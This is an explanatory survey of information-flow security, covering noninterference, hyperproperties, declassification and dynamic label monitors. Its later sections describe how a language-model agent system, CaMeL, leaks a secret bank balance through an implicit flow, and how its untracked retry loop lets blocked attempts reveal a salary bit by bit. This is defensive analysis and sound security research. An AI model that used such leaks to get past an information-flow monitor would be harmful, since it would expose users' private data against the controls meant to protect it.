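The unwinding conditions need one adjustment, which Rushby illustrates with a machine that has three registers, u, v and x. One user sets u to 1, another sets v to 2, and a trusted intermediary puts their sum in x. An observer can see only x. Ordinary step consistency fails when the intermediary acts, because two states with the same x can have different values of u and v. Rushby's weaker condition compares only states that look the same both to the observer and to the user who gives the command. Since the intermediary can see u and v, such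 states produce the same sum. Haigh and Young had kept the ordinary condition in their unwinding theorem, which Rushby argued was probably either false or of little use. He checked the proof of his own theorem with a theorem-proving program.

The policy controls the route that information takes but not what the intermediary lets through, so Rita could release every secret report and still comply. Rushby treats the correct behaviour of components such as Crypto and Bypass as a separate problem.

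Van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, recalls his objection that the definition also permits information flows contrary to an informal understanding of the policy. Suppose Hana and Hugo keep separate secrets and have different release officers. Hana gives a command, Hugo gives one, and then both officers release something to Leo. Because ipurge keeps all four commands in order, the definition allows Leo's screen to show whether Hana or Hugo acted first. But neither officer is allowed to know this, since each may learn about only one of the two departments. Van der Meyden's alternative definitions, all stricter than Haigh and Young's, track what each user could have known when giving a command and allow others to receive no more than that.

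### Comparing two runs

The original definition deletes, or purges, the secret user's commands, but some secrets cannot be deleted. An employee always has some salary, so it makes more sense to ask what would happen if the salary were different. Van der Meyden gives an equivalent definition that compares two histories directly. If they contain the same public commands in the same order, Leo must see the same thing after both. This follows from the original definition because each history has the same output as its purged version, and the purged versions are identical.

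For a program P that takes an input and returns an output, let x =_L x′ mean that x and x′ are low-equivalent, so that they have the same public part and possibly different secret parts. The requirement is:

for all inputs x and x′, if x =_L x′ then P(x) =_L P(x′).

The program that reports whether a salary is above 100,000 violates this requirement, because it gives different answers for salaries of 90,000 and 120,000.

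A monitor that watches only one run of a program can't decide whether the program satisfies noninterference. Suppose one program publishes "yes" or "no" depending on a secret salary, and another publishes "yes" whatever the salary. If both publish "yes" for a salary of 120,000, the monitor records the same input and output for each, but only the second program is secure.

Computer scientists call the record of one run a trace. An ordinary requirement such as "never send an email after midnight" is a trace property, because it divides traces into good and bad ones, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces are good. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a more general class for requirements like noninterference. If T is the set of all traces that a system can produce, the difference is:

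- T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, where P is a set of traces.
- T satisfies a hyperproperty **H** when T ∈ **H**, where **H** is a set of sets of traces.

Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty can therefore depend on how its traces relate to each other. Noninterference is one useful example. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) also lists average response time, since a slow response is acceptable if enough others are fast.

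Two runs are enough to show a violation of the two-run requirement, so *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) classifies the requirement as a 2-safety property. A tool can check such a property by self-composition. It joins two copies of the program into one, gives them the same public inputs and possibly different secret inputs, and looks for any run of the joined program in which the copies' public outputs differ. This reduces a check on pairs of runs to a check on single runs of a larger program. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider extends self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, so that engineers can check them with tools already used on industrial designs.

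Access rules are easier to enforce than noninterference while a system runs because they are trace properties. A reference monitor can refuse a forbidden read without knowing about any other run. Ryan explains that moving from noninterference to access rules requires assumptions about the system's architecture and what its operations do. Enforcement in programming languages involves a similar tradeoff, using rules that are stricter than noninterference but that a tool can check.

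### Systems with more than one possible outcome

Goguen and Meseguer's formula assumes that each history leads to one output. Many systems are nondeterministic, so the same history may lead to several outputs. According to Ryan, this may be because designers add randomness, as in cryptography, or because a model leaves out internal details that would have determined the result.

Requiring low-equivalent inputs to always give the same public output is too strict. A machine that shows Leo a fresh coin toss would fail, because two runs with identical inputs can show different sides of the coin, even though the toss reveals nothing about Hana.

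Sutherland proposed a weaker requirement in 1986, called nondeducibility. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* explains that he treats each complete run of a system as a possible world. What Leo sees rules out some of these worlds. The system is secure if Leo's observations never rule out a sequence of secret inputs that was possible before he looked.

The slides illustrate this with a cipher. One secret user supplies a message bit m, and another supplies a random bit k. Leo receives m ⊕ k, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If Leo sees 1, m could be 0 with k = 1, or 1 with k = 0. He cannot rule out either message, so the cipher satisfies nondeducibility. It fails the original definition because deleting the secret users' inputs can change what Leo receives. Nondeducibility gives the more sensible answer here. The two definitions agree for a deterministic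 system with one secret user and one public user.

McLean objected that nondeducibility describes the sharing of information and not its flow. Let H be a possible sequence of secret inputs and L a possible public observation. Nondeducibility requires that p(H | L) > 0 whenever p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0. But the rules of probability give

p(H | L) p(L) = p(L | H) p(H),

so p(H | L) is zero exactly when p(L | H) is zero. If Leo's observation excludes one of Hana's inputs, then that input also excludes Leo's observation. The definition therefore can't distinguish a flow from Hana to Leo from a flow in the opposite direction.

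In McLean's example, a public user chooses a number. The system shows it to a secret user, who must then choose a different one. A public user who chose 7 knows that the secret user did not choose 7, so the system violates nondeducibility, even though the public user's choice limited the secret user's and no information flowed from the secret user to the public one. Sutherland's definition of nondeducibility can avoid this problem if it covers only systems that accept every input at any time. McLean replied that a definition of information flow should not force that restriction on a security model. The objection therefore matters mainly for systems that reject some inputs.

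McCullough's generalised noninterference is closer than nondeducibility to the idea of changing the secret inputs and leaving everything else in place. If secret inputs are inserted or deleted anywhere in a possible run, the system must have a run with those changes that is otherwise the same, except perhaps in what secret users see. Nondeducibility is weaker because a run that contains the required secret inputs counts even if they all arrive after Leo has stopped looking.

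*Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) shows the logical difference between the definitions. With π, π′ and π″ standing for runs, they are roughly:

- **Noninterference:** for all π and π′, if their public inputs are the same, their public outputs are the same.
- **Generalised noninterference:** for all π and π′, there exists a π″ with the public inputs and outputs of π and the secret inputs of π′.

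The coin-toss machine satisfies the generalised version because it can show either side of the coin whatever Hana does. But the words "there exists" make the property harder to check. Two runs are no longer enough to prove a violation, because one must also show that the system has no suitable third run.

McLean found a gap in how both definitions treat secret outputs. A system could generate a secret cryptographic key from public data, send it to Leo, and still satisfy both definitions, because the system had no secret input to protect. McLean suggested treating the key-generating program as an additional secret input.

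### Joining and refining secure systems

Engineers build large systems from parts, so they want to prove each part secure and conclude that the whole is secure. McCullough found that generalised noninterference doesn't allow this inference, because two systems that each satisfy it can still leak a secret when connected.

The cipher can be adapted to show how. Suppose that it now generates k itself and shows k to the secret side before accepting m. All the parts run on one clock, so each input arrives on time. The cipher still satisfies generalised noninterference, because for any message and any public output there is a k that produces that output. Now connect it to a second component, which receives a secret bit x from Hana and sends the cipher m = x ⊕ k. The second component sends nothing to Leo, so it is secure on its own. But Leo receives

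m ⊕ k = (x ⊕ k) ⊕ k = x,

which is Hana's secret.

A person could do what the second component does, by looking at k before choosing each message. Wittbold and Johnson raised this problem for nondeducibility in 1990. They proposed comparing the secret user's strategies instead of fixed lists of inputs. A strategy is a rule for choosing each input based on what that user has seen so far. The two comparisons can give different results in systems with a clock, but Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that they give the same result in systems without one, where a secret command can always arrive too late to affect what Leo sees.

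McCullough replaced generalised noninterference with restrictiveness, a stronger property that does survive composition. Other researchers proposed many more variants, and Ryan notes that they still disagreed about whether a good definition of security has to survive composition.

Refinement causes a different problem. A designer often starts with a specification that permits several behaviours, and a programmer then implements some of them. The implementation refines the specification if it adds no new traces. Refinement preserves every trace property, since removing traces can't introduce a bad one, but Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out that refinement can make a secure system insecure.

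Suppose that a specification lets a machine show Leo either 0 or 1, whatever Hana's secret bit is. It allows four traces:

| Hana's bit | Leo sees | Allowed by the specification | Kept by the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The specification satisfies generalised noninterference because Leo may see either value, whatever Hana's secret bit is. A programmer might implement the choice of value by displaying whatever is already in memory, which happens to be Hana's bit. The specification allows every trace of this implementation, but Leo now sees her secret.

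The stricter two-run requirement still holds after refinement, because removing traces cannot create a pair that violates it. It would have ruled out this specification from the start, but also the harmless coin toss. A designer who wants to allow randomness therefore has to specify how the implementation makes its random choices.

### Adding probabilities

Nondeducibility and generalised noninterference consider only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The Purdue slides illustrate this weakness by changing the cipher so that k is 0 in 99% of cases. Leo still can't exclude either message, but if both are equally likely, he can guess that the message equals what he received and be right 99% of the time. McLean describes a machine that responds to a public command by printing either an earlier secret input or a random string. It satisfies generalised noninterference because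 any string it prints might have been random. But if the machine chooses between the two by tossing a coin, Leo can find the secret by repeating the command and looking for the string that recurs.

A probabilistic definition compares how likely each public output is. James Gray developed a version called probabilistic noninterference around 1990. Its basic idea is that secret users must not be able to change the probabilities of what public users see. For a program that takes its inputs at the start, this means that for all inputs x =_L x′ and every public output o,

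Pr[P(x) gives o] = Pr[P(x′) gives o].

With a fair random bit that nobody sees, the cipher passes, because Leo receives 0 half the time whichever message is sent. With the biased bit, he receives 0 with probability 0.99 if the message is 0 and 0.01 if it is 1, so the cipher fails. The same kind of comparison is a natural starting point for programs that call a language model, because the model's output is also random.

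For systems that keep running, McLean proposed a condition that he called the Flow Model. Let L_t be the values of all public objects at time t, and let H_s and L_s be the complete earlier histories of the secret and public objects. The condition is

p(L_t | H_s and L_s) = p(L_t | L_s).

Learning the secret history must not help someone who already knows the public history predict the next public values. McLean uses complete histories because conditions on the previous state alone reject some harmless systems. In his example, a system must write each new public value to a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The audit file then predicts the public file without affecting it, since both get their values from the same public source. Earlier public data may already allow the same prediction, in which case the system satisfies the Flow Model. McLean did not claim that using complete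 histories would resolve every such case, because a statistical link alone doesn't establish a cause.

Whether the cipher meets McLean's condition can also depend on which objects are modeled as secret. The cipher fails if its random bit k is part of the secret history, because k and m together determine exactly what Leo receives, but it passes if k is noise inside the machine that no user sees. When the secret side can see k before choosing its message, as in the composition example, k must be part of the secret history, and the condition correctly rejects the cipher.

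## How can a programming language track where information goes?

Proving a machine secure by unwinding requires finding a suitable relation between its states and checking three conditions. For an ordinary program, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can do most of the checking if the programmer declares a label for each variable. Denning outlined such a check in her paper on lattices, and *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) worked it out in detail.

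The check uses one new operation. The meet of two labels, A ⊓ B, is the most restrictive label that may flow to both of them, so L ⊓ H = L. The compiler then applies a rule to each kind of statement:

- **Assignment:** for `y = f(x1, ..., xn)`, the join of the labels of `x1` to `xn` must be able to flow to the label of `y`.
- **Conditional:** for `if e: S`, the join of the labels in `e` must be able to flow to the meet of the labels of all variables that `S` may assign to. Loops follow the same rule.

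Here is a shortened version of Denning and Denning's example:

```
while i <= 100:
    flag = read(public_flags)
    x = read(secret_numbers)
    if flag:
        n = n + 1
        total = total + x
    i = i + 1
write(secret_results, total / n)
```

The variables `i`, `n` and `flag` are public, while `x` and `total` are secret. The assignment to `total` passes because H ⊔ H ⊑ H. The test on `flag` passes because L ⊑ L ⊓ H, and the last line passes because the result goes to a secret file. If the programmer changed `if flag` to `if x > 0`, the check would become H ⊑ L ⊓ H, which is false, so the compiler would reject the program. The rejection would be correct because the public variable `n` would then count how many of the secret numbers were positive.

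No compiler can accept exactly the secure programs. Denning and Denning show this with the statement "if f(x) halts then y := 0". A compiler that always knew whether information could flow from `x` to `y` here would also know whether any given computation halts, which is impossible. Their rules therefore check every flow that a program specifies, even one that can never happen. For example, if `z` may not flow to `y`, the compiler rejects

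```
if x == 0:
    if x != 0: y = z
```

although the assignment never runs.

### The program-counter label

A monitor that checks a program while it runs meets one instruction at a time, so it needs another way to handle conditionals. Fenton found one in the early 1970s for an abstract computer that he called the Data Mark Machine. He gave a label to the program counter, the register that records which instruction comes next. As Denning describes it, the machine works as follows:

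1. On entering a conditional, it saves the current program-counter label on a stack and joins the label of the condition to it.
2. Before each assignment, it joins the program-counter label to the labels of the values used. If the result may not flow to the variable's label, it skips the assignment.
3. On leaving the conditional, it takes the saved label back from the stack.

Suppose that `salary` is secret and above 100,000, and that `report` and `done` are public:

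| Instruction | Program-counter label | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report = 0` | L | L ⊑ L | runs |
| `if salary > 100000:` | changes from L to H | none | enters the branch |
| `report = 1` | H | H ⊑ L fails | skipped |
| end of the conditional | returns to L | none | continues |
| `done = 1` | L | L ⊑ L | runs |

With a salary of 90,000, the program never reaches `report = 1`, so `report` is 0 in both cases. Fenton proved that whenever every variable has a fixed label, the machine can ignore the branches it doesn't take.

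However, the machine has to skip forbidden assignments silently. Denning points out that a program could otherwise reveal a secret number x by attempting x forbidden assignments and having its owner count the entries in the error log. Silent skipping makes programs hard to debug. Checking before the program runs avoids this problem and adds no running time, but it cannot cover flows caused by faulty hardware or by a language implementation that lets programs write past the end of an array.

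### A type system with a proof

Denning and Denning proved that their compiler checks every flow a program specifies, but they did not connect this to what an observer sees. Later researchers attached a label to every value at run time and proved that the compiler's checks agreed with those labels, but not that the labels were right. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) connected the checks to what an observer sees by proving a form of noninterference for an ordinary language with no labels at run time.

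They rewrote Denning's conditions as a type system. Programmers already use types to stop a program from, say, adding a number to a name. Here the types are labels. An expression has type τ if it reads only variables labelled τ or lower. A command has type τ cmd if it assigns only to variables labelled τ or higher. The two main rules are below, and the compiler may conclude what is under a line only if everything above it holds:

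```
x : τ var      e : τ
--------------------
   x := e : τ cmd

e : τ      c : τ cmd      c′ : τ cmd
------------------------------------
    if e then c else c′ : τ cmd
```

Each rule requires the same τ throughout, but the compiler has some freedom in choosing it. It can treat a public expression as secret. It can also treat an H cmd as an L cmd, because a command that changes only secret variables changes only variables labelled L or higher.

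Suppose that `salary` and `bonus` are both secret:

```
if salary > 100000 then bonus := 1 else bonus := 0
```

The constants 1 and 0 can have type H, so both assignments have type H cmd. The condition also has type H, so the conditional rule applies with τ = H and the compiler accepts the program.

Now replace `bonus` with the public variable `report`:

```
if salary > 100000 then report := 1 else report := 0
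```

Each assignment has type L cmd, but the condition has type H. The compiler cannot treat a secret condition as public. It also cannot treat an L cmd as an H cmd, because the command changes a public variable. No choice of τ satisfies the rule, so the compiler rejects the program.

The soundness theorem concerns two runs of a command c that has a type. If the runs start from memories μ and ν that agree on every variable whose label may flow to τ, and both finish, then their final memories μ′ and ν′ also agree on those variables. With τ = L, this is the two-run form of noninterference, except that it applies only when both runs finish.

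The proof relies on two facts that resemble Bell and LaPadula's conditions: a public expression reads no secret variables, and an H cmd changes no public ones. If the condition of a conditional is public, it has the same value in both runs, so both take the same branch. If it is secret, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can change the public variables, which are all the assumed observer sees.

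Volpano and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on their language being small. Adding an operator that relabels untrusted data as trusted breaks the theorem. Adding a random-number function also breaks it, for the same reason that the harmless coin toss fails the two-run requirement.

### Fenton's example

Fixed labels are inconvenient when a variable holds public data at one moment and secret data at another. They also don't suit languages such as JavaScript, where programmers don't declare types. A monitor can instead update labels as the program runs. Whenever the program assigns to a variable, the monitor sets the variable's label to the join of the program-counter label and the labels of the values used.

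Fenton found a program that defeats this method. The variable `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public:

```
b = False
c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

| | If `a` is true | If `a` is false |
|---|---|---|
| First conditional | skipped | runs |
| `c` afterwards | false, labelled L | true, labelled H |
| Second conditional | runs | skipped |
| `b` at the end | true, labelled L | false, labelled L |

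At the end of both runs, `b` equals `a` but has the label L. When `a` is true, the monitor does not raise the label of `c`, because no assignment to `c` has run under the secret condition. But `c` is still false, which reveals that `a` is true, and the second conditional copies this information into `b`.

Denning gives two repairs. In the first, used by Fenton and later by Gat and Saal, when the machine leaves a conditional, it restores the old value and label of any variable whose label rose inside. In the second, which Denning preferred, a compiler reads the program before it runs and adds, at the end of the first conditional, an instruction that raises the label of `c` whether or not the branch ran.

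In *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, Austin and Flanagan (2009) wanted a check for JavaScript that needed no analysis in advance. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, a program may assign to a variable only if the program-counter label may flow to the variable's current label. In Fenton's example, if `a` is false, the program tries to assign to `c` while the program-counter label is H and the label of `c` is L, so the monitor stops the run. If `a` is true, the program finishes with `b` true. An observer never sees `b` end as false, but can infer from a missing result that `a` may be false.

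The rule also stops harmless programs:

```
y = True
if a: y = False
y = True
publish(y)
```

This program publishes `True` whatever the value of `a`, but if `a` is true the monitor stops it at the second line. In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), Austin and Flanagan relaxed the rule. Their monitor allows the assignment and marks `y` as partially leaked, meaning that it might have had a public label if the secret had been different. The next line overwrites `y` and removes the mark, so the program finishes. This monitor stops a program only if it uses partially leaked data in a sensitive operation, such as choosing a branch, so it would stop Fenton's example at the second conditional.

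The programmer can prevent this by raising the label of `c` to H just before the second conditional, whichever branch ran earlier. Austin and Flanagan also describe a way to find automatically where such upgrades are needed. A website first releases a version that inserts the missing upgrades as people use it but gives no security guarantee, and later switches to a version that enforces the policy.

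Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, Russo and Sabelfeld compared analyzing a program before it runs with monitoring it during the run. With fixed labels, a monitor can safely accept more than a compiler because it has to check only the path taken. When labels can change, a monitor that checks only that path must either miss some leaks or stop some programs that a compiler could accept.

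Garby and colleagues found Fenton's leak again in CaMeL, an agent system in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as it runs the program. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But it raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so a program can store the result of the comparison on the balance in a variable, as in Fenton's example, and then use that variable to decide whether to send the email.

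### What stopping reveals

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues compares only pairs of runs that both finish, and stopping Fenton's program partway still lets an observer learn something from the missing result. Researchers call such a guarantee termination-insensitive. For a deterministic program P, it requires that

for all inputs x =_L x′, if P(x) and P(x′) both finish, then P(x) =_L P(x′).

The program `while salary > 100000: pass` satisfies this requirement, even though anyone who sees whether it finishes learns whether the salary is above 100,000. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) describe this leak as a tradeoff for allowing ordinary loops to depend on secrets. Defenders of the requirement usually argued that a single run either finishes or doesn't, so it reveals at most one bit.

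That defence fails for programs that publish results as they go. Suppose that `salary` is a whole number from 0 to 199,999:

```
for i in range(200000):
    while i == salary: pass
    publish(i)
```

Denning and Denning's rules accept the program because the inner loop assigns no variables and each published number is public. If the salary is 90,000, the program publishes every number up to 89,999 and then stops publishing. When the guarantee is extended to such programs, two runs may not publish different numbers at the same point, but one run may stop publishing earlier than the other.

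A crash can reveal a secret in the same way. In an example from Denning and Denning, a program repeatedly adds a secret number x to a total and publishes how many additions it has made. The program stops when the total becomes too large for the computer to store. If the largest number the computer can store is 2,147,483,647 and the last published count is 21,474, then x is about 100,000. Denning and Denning proposed disabling such stops unless the programmer had declared what should happen, so that the compiler could check the resulting flows.

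Askarov and colleagues also showed that an attacker can do no better than brute force, in effect trying possible values one by one, so the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the secret. A program like the one above can leak a 32-bit number in under six seconds, but at the same rate a 64-bit number would take about 800 years. Termination-insensitive noninterference is therefore reasonable protection for a long, randomly chosen cryptographic key, but poor protection for a salary, which has few possible values.

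### Running the program once per label

In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens proposed running a program once for each label instead of tracking flows inside it. Each run receives the real inputs that may flow to its label and default values in place of the others, and it produces only the outputs that carry its label.

Suppose the default salary is 0 in the program that publishes whether a salary is above 100,000. The public run receives 0 and publishes "no". The secret run receives the real salary, but the system discards its public output. An outsider sees "no" whatever the salary is, because the run that produced the answer never received the real salary. The method also handles Fenton's example without inspecting any branch. If the system schedules the runs so that a stalled secret run cannot delay the public one, the method also prevents leaks through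 termination.

A program that already satisfies noninterference behaves as before, as Barthe, Crespo and colleagues note in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*. The harmless program that publishes `y` therefore needs no special treatment. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), every known method that gives security without false alarms relies on running programs more than once. Since no method can detect violations exactly, these methods silently change what insecure programs do. This may confuse users, since someone who reads the published "no" cannot tell that it describes a default salary.

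The number of runs grows with the number of labels. Pairing two levels of secrecy with two of trust gives four runs. If each label is a set of permitted readers, ten people give 1,024 possible labels.

### One label for a whole computation

LIO, an extension of the Haskell language, instead keeps a single current label for a whole computation and everything in it. The idea comes from operating systems that label whole processes. The current label starts low and rises whenever the computation reads something more secret. From then on, the computation may write only to places the current label may flow to.

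Fenton's example cannot leak here. Testing `a` raises the current label to H, so both `b` and `c` count as secret whichever branches run. The monitor doesn't need to analyze the skipped branches.

The drawback is that the current label also covers data unrelated to the secret. If a program reads a salary, the monitor won't then let it publish a lunch menu. Letting individual variables carry their own changing labels would help. But in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn that a naive version opens a high-capacity covert channel, and they present an extension of LIO that avoids it.

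The harmless program that publishes `y` shows how the approaches differ in what they accept:

| Approach | What happens to the program |
|---|---|
| Type system, with `y` declared public | rejected before it runs |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | stopped if `a` is true |
| Permissive upgrade | finishes |
| Secure multi-execution | finishes |
| One label for the computation | stopped in every run, by `publish` at the latest |

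### Code generated at run time

Some programs do not exist until shortly before they run. A web page may assemble JavaScript from text and execute it, and a language model may write a program to carry out a user's request. Labels attached to values at run time suit such code best, provided that the interpreter maintains them. The interpreter then applies the same checks to every instruction, regardless of who or what wrote it. *Information-Flow Security for a Core of JavaScript* (Hedin and Sabelfeld, 2012) applies this approach to a subset of JavaScript that includes running newly created code.

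A compiler could still check a generated program just before it runs, but it would need to know the labels in advance. Denning notes that certification cannot be used when the inputs' labels change with their contents. An assistant that opens a mailbox, for example, can't tell who wrote each message until it fetches it. Static analysis is more useful as a supplement to run-time monitoring, because it can cover branches that a monitor would miss. *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (2009) combines the two, doing most of the analysis beforehand and leaving only small checks for run time.

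Secure multi-execution also works on code that nobody has analysed. For an agent, though, each extra run may need its own calls to a language model, which cost money and take time. Because a model's answers are random, the public and secret runs might also follow different plans. Keeping a single label for the whole computation adds little overhead and needs no analysis, but after reading one secret file the program could not publish anything.

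The text of a generated program is data too. If a model wrote the program after reading the salary file, the model's choice of instructions may reveal a salary, so the interpreter should start the program with the program-counter label at H. For this reason, LLMbda, a language for agents by Garby and colleagues, combines fine and coarse labels. Each value has its own label, while the conversation with the model has one label that covers every message sent to the model. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive, probabilistic form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those that generate and run code.

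The protection a termination-insensitive guarantee gives depends on who wrote the code. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov consider it a practical compromise for code that can be trusted not to exploit termination, but want a stronger guarantee for untrusted code. A program counts as untrusted if it was written by a model that has read a stranger's message.

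Agents also tend to retry when something fails. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels. Whether the monitor blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop can record the result and test the next bit. The brute-force limit does not apply, because each attempt gives a new yes-or-no answer. Learning a salary below 200,000 takes only 18 such answers, instead of up to 200,000 published numbers. To close this leak, the system must also track labels in the retry loop, so that the record that an attempt was blocked carries the label of the data that caused the block.

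## When may a system release a secret or trust outside data on purpose?

Many programs have to reveal part of a secret to do their job. The standard example is a password checker:

```
def check(guess):
    return guess == password
```

Suppose somebody enters `tulip` into a program that checks passwords. The program returns `True` if the password is `tulip` and `False` if it is `walnut`. The public input is the same in both runs but the public output differs, so the program violates noninterference. Rejecting every guess would satisfy noninterference, but nobody could log in. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives two other useful programs that noninterference forbids. One publishes the average of a list of secret salaries, and the other reveals a secret to a buyer after receiving payment.

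Programmers handle such cases with explicit exceptions. Declassification relabels secret data as less secret, for example from H to L. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, from U to T. Both change only the label, not the value. In the password checker, the programmer would write `declassify(guess == password)`. But a careless programmer could write `declassify(password)`, so a system that allows exceptions needs a policy for them.

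### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort policies for releasing secrets by whether they govern what information a program releases, who releases it, where in the system it is released, or when.

Delimited release, a policy by Sabelfeld and Myers, covers what a program releases. The programmer marks certain expressions as releasable. If two starting memories have the same public data and give every marked expression the same value, the program must produce the same public output from both. Suppose that the marked expression is the average of two secret salaries, `a` and `b`. Salaries of 90,000 and 110,000 have the same average as salaries of 80,000 and 120,000, so an outsider must not be able to tell these cases apart. The policy therefore rejects this program:

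```
b = a
publish(declassify((a + b) / 2))
```

It publishes 90,000 in the first case and 80,000 in the second, which is the salary `a` each time.

Delimited release does not account for how hard it is to work out a secret. Suppose the marked expression is a hash of a password, a scrambled version that should be impractical to reverse. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a program may then publish the password itself whenever no other password has the same hash, because the hash determines the password in principle and the definition treats both as the same information.

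A policy on what a program releases can also fail if an attacker chooses what it releases. In another of their examples, a shop may log up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits the shop logs gets all sixteen in four purchases. A policy on who releases information could let only the card's owner choose the digits. The decentralised label model, described below, is a general policy of this kind.

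Rushby's intransitive policies specify where a release happens. Under one such policy, Hana's reports may reach Leo only through the release officer, Rita. The same idea can apply to places in a program, so that only marked statements may release secrets. Researchers disagree about what a mark covers. Suppose a program publishes one of two salaries, depending on a secret flag, and marks both publishing statements. A definition by Mantel and Sands rejects the program because the unmarked test on the flag also affects the output, while one by Dam accepts it.

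Policies on when a system may release a secret often tie the release to another event. For example, a seller may release a software key only after confirming payment. Chong and Myers attach such conditions to the labels of variables. Volpano and Smith instead limit speed, requiring that an attacker be unable to learn a whole secret in time polynomial in its length. This suits password checks, since an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually find any password. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, combine rules on what is released, where and when, and require that an attacker's knowledge grow only at explicit declassifications.

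### Labels with owners

In earlier systems, a trusted program with authority over everyone's data handled declassification. That doesn't work when the people sharing a system have no authority they all trust. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) therefore lets each owner control the release of their own data.

In this decentralised label model, a label is a set of policies, each consisting of an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. The label

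{Ann: Bob, Cara; Dev: Cara, Eli}

contains one policy from Ann and one from Dev. A person may read the data only if every policy permits it, so only Cara may read it. When a program combines data from two sources, the result carries the policies of both. Unlike the simpler reader sets that Costa and colleagues use, the label keeps the two lists of readers separate, so Ann can later add a reader to her own policy without weakening Dev's.

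In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, who prepares his tax form with a program called WebTax but does not trust it with his data. Preparer, the firm that supplies WebTax, has a database that it wants to keep secret from Bob.

| Data | Label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's tax data | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |
| Preparer's database | {Preparer: Preparer} | Preparer |
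| Tax form before release | {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} | nobody |
| Tax form after release | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |

WebTax runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's policy from the finished form and let Bob read it. It cannot remove Bob's policy, so it cannot send his data to anyone else, and Bob doesn't need to inspect the program's code.

The general rule uses the relation ⊑ between labels. Leaving aside cases where one party acts for another, L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that every policy in L₁ has a counterpart in L₂ with the same owner and no additional readers. Let L_A contain, for each owner whose authority the program has, a policy that permits no readers. The program may relabel data from L₁ to L₂ when

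L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A.

For the tax form, L₂ ⊔ L_A is {Bob: Bob; Preparer: no readers}. Both policies on the unreleased form have counterparts in this label, so the release is allowed. If WebTax also tried to remove Bob's policy, that policy would have no counterpart and the check would fail. A compiler can check most relabelling in advance, but declassification needs a run-time check that the program has the owner's authority.

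The model doesn't limit what Bob can learn from the forms that Preparer releases to him. He could submit many invented tax returns and study the results to reconstruct part of the database. Myers and Liskov suggest that Preparer charge more for each form than the information in it is worth.

### Robust declassification

An owner's program may release data because an attacker has influenced it, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records because a user supplied the wrong file name. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the danger with a program like this one, in which `z` is secret and `x` and `y` are public:

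```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can set `x` controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can also copy another secret into `z` controls what it releases. Robust declassification forbids both kinds of influence by requiring that an active attacker, who can change untrusted data and code, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only observes the program.

For programs that finish, let P(v, w) be the public output when the secret input is v and the untrusted input is w. The requirement is roughly that, for all secrets v₁ and v₂ and all untrusted inputs w₁ and w₂,

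P(v₁, w₁) = P(v₂, w₁) exactly when P(v₁, w₂) = P(v₂, w₂).

If one attack cannot distinguish two secrets, no other attack may distinguish them. Suppose that the attacker controls `x` in the program above and that `y` starts at 0:

| | `x` is false | `x` is true |
|---|---|---|
| `z` is 5 | `y` ends as 0 | `y` ends as 5 |
| `z` is 7 | `y` ends as 0 | `y` ends as 7 |

The attacker can distinguish the two secrets by setting `x` to true but not by setting it to false, so the declassification isn't robust. Detecting this takes four runs because we have to change the secret to see whether the program releases something, and change the attack to see whether the attacker controls the release. Noninterference needs only two runs because it forbids any release.

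If only trusted code can set `x` and `z`, the program is robust even though it may publish all of `z`. Robustness doesn't determine whether the programmer should have published `z`. It lets a reviewer examine what the program releases when nobody attacks it, without considering every possible attack.

The password checker is not robust. Guessing `daisy` gives the same result whether the password is `tulip` or `walnut`, but guessing `tulip` gives different results, so the person guessing influences what the program reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore let trusted code endorse the guess before the comparison, and they define a weaker condition, qualified robustness, that allows endorsed data to influence a release.

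### Nonmalleable information flow

Unrestricted endorsement creates a new weakness, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show with another version of the password checker:

```
def check(guess):      # guess has label (U, H)
    g = endorse(guess)
    return declassify(g == password)
```

Languages that enforce robust declassification accept this program because the guess is trusted by the time it affects the release. But the guess is also labelled secret, so secret data may flow into it. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere can therefore call `check(password)`, which makes the comparison succeed and lets an attacker log in without knowing the password.

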